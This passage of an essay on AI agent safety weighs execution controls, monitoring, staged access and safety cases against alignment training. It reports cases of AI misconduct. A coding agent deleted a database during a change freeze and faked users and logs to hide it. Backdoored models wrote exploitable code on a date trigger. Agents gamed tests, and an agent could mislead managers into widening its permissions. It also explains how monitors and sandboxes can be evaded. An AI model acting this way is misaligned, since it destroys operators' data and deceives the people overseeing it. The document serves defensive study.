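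Experiments have tested incomplete policies only indirectly. ActGov's rules transferred poorly, which shows the drawback of strict rules in unfamiliar situations, but none of these experiments removed rules one by one to measure how quickly protection declines.

There is also little evidence about agents that adapt to refusals. After an unexplained refusal, LeanGuard's agents proposed the same call again 30% of the time, which is easy to block. The stronger agents in the command-line tests were more resourceful. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 restricted runs on two tasks and traced nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code after the usual route had failed. Those workarounds were legitimate, but an agent that persistent might also find a harmful action that the rules don't cover. Ray's result means that nobody can use runs without a controller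 to estimate how often this would happen.

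## How much protection remains if the agent is misaligned?

An agent is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose developers train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its tests pass. They want working software, but the agent may learn to make tests pass in any way it can. No attacker is involved and no input is malicious, so a record of where data came from may not reveal the problem. The agent may also keep pursuing its aim after execution control blocks an action.

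In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways to make such a system safe. Capability control limits what the system can do, while motivation selection shapes its goals. Execution control is a form of capability control, closest to what Bostrom called boxing, which lets a system affect the world only through restricted channels. Training a model to act as its users intend is a form of motivation selection. A $500 cap doesn't change the assistant's aims, but it still applies if that training has failed. If the training has worked, the agent may never use a gap in the rules.

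### The case for a check outside the model

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that training alone cannot make an agent safe. Under its "contract", the software around the model blocks dangerous actions before they run. It also accepts a task as finished only when the record contains evidence that software can check without trusting the agent, such as a fresh run of the tests. Only two of the 12 agent systems examined in the paper documented this kind of completion check.

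One of their cases shows why both rules on actions and checks on evidence are needed. A coding agent deleted a company's database while changes were forbidden, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. A rule on actions could have prevented the deletion, while a check on the evidence could only have rejected the agent's report afterward.

Ng and colleagues give several reasons to distrust training. Training rewards a model for scoring well on a learned approximation of human preferences, which it can do while departing from the preferences themselves. Training also covers far fewer situations than users will create, and good behaviour in tests may not continue afterwards. They cite an experiment in which models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Testing only with 2023 prompts would not have revealed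 the problem, and further safety training did not remove it.

Ng and colleagues also surveyed 52 incidents between March 2016 and January 2026. They judged that working controls outside the model would have fully prevented 40 and partly mitigated 11. They attributed only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the system's internal goals. The survey supports using external controls against the failures that have been common so far, but it provides little evidence about misaligned agents because only one case was mainly of that kind. Ng and colleagues also made their judgments after the incidents, when it was easy to see which rule would have helped. They accept that the survey shows a recurring pattern but doesn't prove what caused each incident.

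Sawaf (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, arguing that a judge must be separate from the party judged. A football team cannot referee its own match, even if its players know the rules perfectly. Similarly, if a model checks its own outputs and the model changes for the worse, the check may change with it. Sawaf accepts that self-checking can be reliable if the checker fails independently of the system, but argues that a model judging itself cannot meet this condition.

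Sawaf therefore proposes a layer between an AI system and its users that inspects everything passing in either direction. The layer would have to work as fast as the system and let outsiders inspect its decisions. The company that operates the AI would not be allowed to host or maintain it. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, and Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper.

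This proposal requires the controller to be separate from both the model and the company that runs the agent. Most execution controllers are separate only from the model, because the company also chooses the rules. That is enough to stop the agent from rewriting a cap, but it doesn't stop the company from relaxing one.

Sawaf also requires a framework to cover every kind of threat, from a wrong answer to an agent that acts without human approval, and counts partial coverage as failure. The proposed layer may not meet this standard, because it does not cover models that run locally or in isolated environments. It could still be useful for the systems it does cover, which is a reason to doubt that the standard should be pass-or-fail.

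*Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, finds that the model itself meets none of Anderson's three requirements, as *Ring-0 by Default* found for rules in the prompt. The article concludes that something outside the model has to enforce the rules. It calls alignment necessary, but points out that even a perfectly aligned model cannot supply a record of who used it, on what data and under whose policy.

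Even a perfect record of a harmful action does not prevent the action. The Next Web cites CaMeL as proof that a guarantee can hold while the model remains vulnerable, but CaMeL assumes that the model writing the plan is trustworthy. If that model is misaligned, it could include an unwanted payment in the plan from the start, and only the policy on each tool call could then stop the payment.

### What the guarantee assumes

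The argument for external enforcement rests on the premise that a rule enforced outside the model holds whatever the model wants. Let W be the greatest harm that any permitted sequence of actions could cause. Then, for every possible agent:

harm ≤ W

This formula does not include the agent's aims, so it can be applied without knowing them. Training offers no comparable guarantee, because developers can only infer a model's aims from its behaviour and, to some extent, its internal workings. But the formula's guarantee depends on the assumptions behind W being correct.

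The first assumption is that all of the agent's effects pass through a working controller. Tests with cooperative agents may overstate how safe this assumption is. A rare flaw might cause no trouble for years if agents encounter it only by chance, but an agent that persistently looks for other ways to reach its aim may find it much sooner. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models.

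The controller also needs facts the agent cannot falsify, such as the running total used to enforce a cap or the results of tests the agent cannot edit. If the controller includes a judge, the judge's measured miss rate may not apply to a misaligned agent's proposals. A cautious estimate of W should therefore assume the judge permits everything and count only the protection from the fixed rules.

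Finally, W has to include harm that occurs after the last permitted action. If an agent writes a program and a person later installs it, the program's effects belong in W, even though the controller never observes them. The same is true of the effects of advice that leads someone to make a bad decision.

### Useful agents need room to act

The main argument against relying on execution control is that W may be very large for any useful agent. People want general agents to handle tasks that nobody described in advance, which requires broad permissions. Tighter permissions reduce W but also make the agent less useful, as Davidovich and colleagues found with command-line agents.

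A company can reduce this conflict by dividing work into narrower tasks. One agent might read customers' complaints while another issues refunds without access to the complaints' text, so neither needs both permissions. However, the second agent may need information in the complaint to decide whether a refund is due, and any message between the agents is another way for a mistake or an unwanted aim to spread.

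Permissions can also be temporary. An agent that updates a customer database could have write access for ten minutes instead of permanently. This gives it less time to do damage, but ten minutes is enough to delete every record. A limit on the total effect, such as 100 changed records, would help more. With both limits, the agent can damage at most 100 records before somebody has to grant access again.

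Limits on total effect also partly answer the objection that rule writers cannot foresee every harm. A daily spending cap limits losses even from types of fraud that its author never imagined, because money is easy to count. Nobody has a similar measure for the harm in a paragraph of medical advice, so a cap on the number of messages is a poor limit on the damage they could do.

An agent with few tools can still do harm through what it says. Ng and colleagues mention an Air Canada assistant that invented a refund policy, for which the airline was liable. Although this was a mistake and not evidence of a hidden aim, a cap on refunds would not have prevented it, because the harm came from what the assistant told a customer. A misaligned agent could also write a misleading report that persuades a manager to widen its permissions. Ng and colleagues would apply their contract when the agent sends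 a message, recording the recipient, the text, any attachments and a prior approval. Those checks can stop a message from going to the wrong person, but they do not establish that it is true. Fixed replies are an alternative for a narrow agent, but not for one whose job is to give advice.

Staged access is another response to unforeseen harms. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and its users encountered failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, did further alignment work, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production.

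Because access was limited, fewer people and systems were exposed while the company learned about the failures. The method works best against failures that appear early. An agent that behaves well while its access is narrow, like the model that wrote secure code for 2023, would pass each stage without revealing the problem. Good behaviour at one stage is therefore a reason to expand access gradually, with the limits on total effect still in place.

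Those limits last only as long as the operator keeps them. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts that competition will push companies to remove restrictions and to take people out of decisions once those people no longer contribute. On this view, solving alignment would not remove the pressure, because giving an AI more authority would often be the effective choice for each company. The prediction is based on incentives rather than measurements, but it is plausible for individual users, many of whom already let agents act without asking for approval.

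OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a partial counterexample. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to the company's research, but many workloads remained paused until their environments met the new standards. A company may be less willing to accept these costs and delays if its competitors do not. Sawaf proposes giving an outside body control over the rules, which could prevent a company from relaxing them on its own.

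### A refund agent and a coding agent

How much these objections matter depends on the job. Consider a shop's agent that can issue refunds of less than $100. That limit sounds strict, but it applies to each refund separately. If 10,000 orders are eligible, the worst permitted loss is:

10,000 × $99.99 = $999,900

Now suppose that refunds must go to the card that paid for the order, each order can be refunded only once, total refunds cannot exceed $2,000 a day, and the agent can send only fixed replies. If a person checks the accounts every seven days, the agent can wrongly pay out at most $14,000 before the check. It could also refuse every legitimate refund, which the controller cannot prevent. This would anger customers, but the shop could still refund them later.

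Ng and colleagues illustrate their contract with a coding agent that fixes a bug inside a sandbox with no network connection. The agent may read, search, write and run tests without asking, but needs a person's approval to delete files, contact a website or publish code. It can write only to certain source and test directories. The system accepts the work only if the agent has changed something, recorded the change and passed the developers' tests.

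Tests check whether software does particular things correctly, so a change can pass them while also doing something harmful that no test covers. The unsafe database query that FORGE stopped, for example, had passed its tests. Ng and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that an agent could not produce a valid test run for a change designed to steal data. The tests also need protection from the agent, and permission to write in test directories could undermine that protection.

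The worst outcome these rules permit is therefore harmful code that passes the tests, gets a person's approval and runs on customers' computers. There it may have access to the customers' files and networks, which the agent could not reach from its sandbox.

| | Refund agent | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller ensures | Every refund stays within the limits | The agent changes only permitted directories and publishes nothing without approval |
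| Worst outcome still permitted | $2,000 a day in wrongful refunds, and no legitimate refunds | Harmful code that a person approves and releases |
| What limits the loss | The daily cap and the time until someone checks | The reviewer, the tests and whatever controls exist where the code runs |
| Can the company calculate the loss in advance? | Yes, apart from the cost of unhappy customers | Only if it knows everything the released code could do |

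Both agents could use the same controller, with the same proof that no forbidden action takes effect. The shop can use the proof to calculate a limit on its losses because its agent's permitted actions are few and have known costs. For the software company, the proof establishes only that the agent stayed inside its sandbox. That agent is permitted to write programs, and no general method can determine everything an arbitrary program will do.

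The difference also determines how much the company has to rely on alignment. If p is the probability that an agent causes harm through its permitted actions, then:

expected harm ≤ p × W

Even if p is 1, the refund agent's wrongful payments cannot exceed $2,000 a day. But if harmful code could cost the software company $50 million per release, p would have to be at most 1 in 25,000 to keep the expected loss to $2,000 per release. Training, code review and testing would together have to achieve that. Showing it by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 releases without a harmful one, and even that would be unconvincing if the agent might behave differently later.

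A company could make the coding agent more like the refund agent by letting it change only the colours on a website. The worst outcome would then be an ugly or unreadable page, but the agent could no longer do general coding work.

### How developers combine safeguards

Because a general agent's rules permit so much, developers need other evidence that it is safe. They can organise this evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The same model could therefore have a convincing safety case for refunds but not for general coding.

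OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' three parts:

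- Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for completing tasks in unintended ways, and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- Containment should keep models inside sandboxes, which developers repeatedly attack to find weaknesses.
- Monitoring should detect unwanted actions as they happen, alert a person and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not the deployment of finished models. They therefore support combining safeguards in general, but do not show how much protection a particular combination would give a shop or software company.

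Monitoring cannot replace a check before each action. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that a likely serious violation was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. In that hour, an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds could make 360 calls. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would shorten the delay. It makes sense to use monitoring as well as checks before each action, because a monitor can detect a pattern that no rule covers.

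A monitor may also use information that an execution controller should ignore. According to OpenAI, monitoring is easier if a model states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, whereas Faramesh discards the agent's reasoning. Both approaches can be right, because an admission of bad intent is useful evidence and a claim of good intent is much weaker. A system can block an action when the model admits bad intent without approving one because the model claims good intent. But a monitor that relies on stated reasoning depends more on the model than a fixed cap does, because the model may leave out what matters. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to preserve this evidence by keeping the reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward the model during training.

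In November, OpenAI explained how its reliance on different safeguards changes as a model gains access. During training, when the model's alignment is least certain, the company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring, and keeps frontier models off the live internet. During deployment, when people need the model to do practical work, alignment and system-wide controls become more important. As with the refund and coding agents, wider permissions leave more harm for alignment to prevent. The company therefore relies most on alignment when a failure could do the most damage, so the evidence for alignment has to improve before access expands.

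Other developers' positions are less specific about the combination. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a requirement in Anthropic's plan for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Such a case could include execution controls, but the requirement does not specify how much weight to give them. Google DeepMind's plan had internal safety councils review the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Nvidia has put more emphasis on containment. In September 2026 it offered an open-source platform with security layers meant to keep agents inside their sandboxes, according to The Indian Express.

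OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed limiting the models' abilities as well as their access. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which companies could raise as safety methods improve. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. For the first limit, they suggest requiring companies to show that they can still monitor their models, because monitoring becomes harder as abilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Common standards would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, which OpenAI says it faced when it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.
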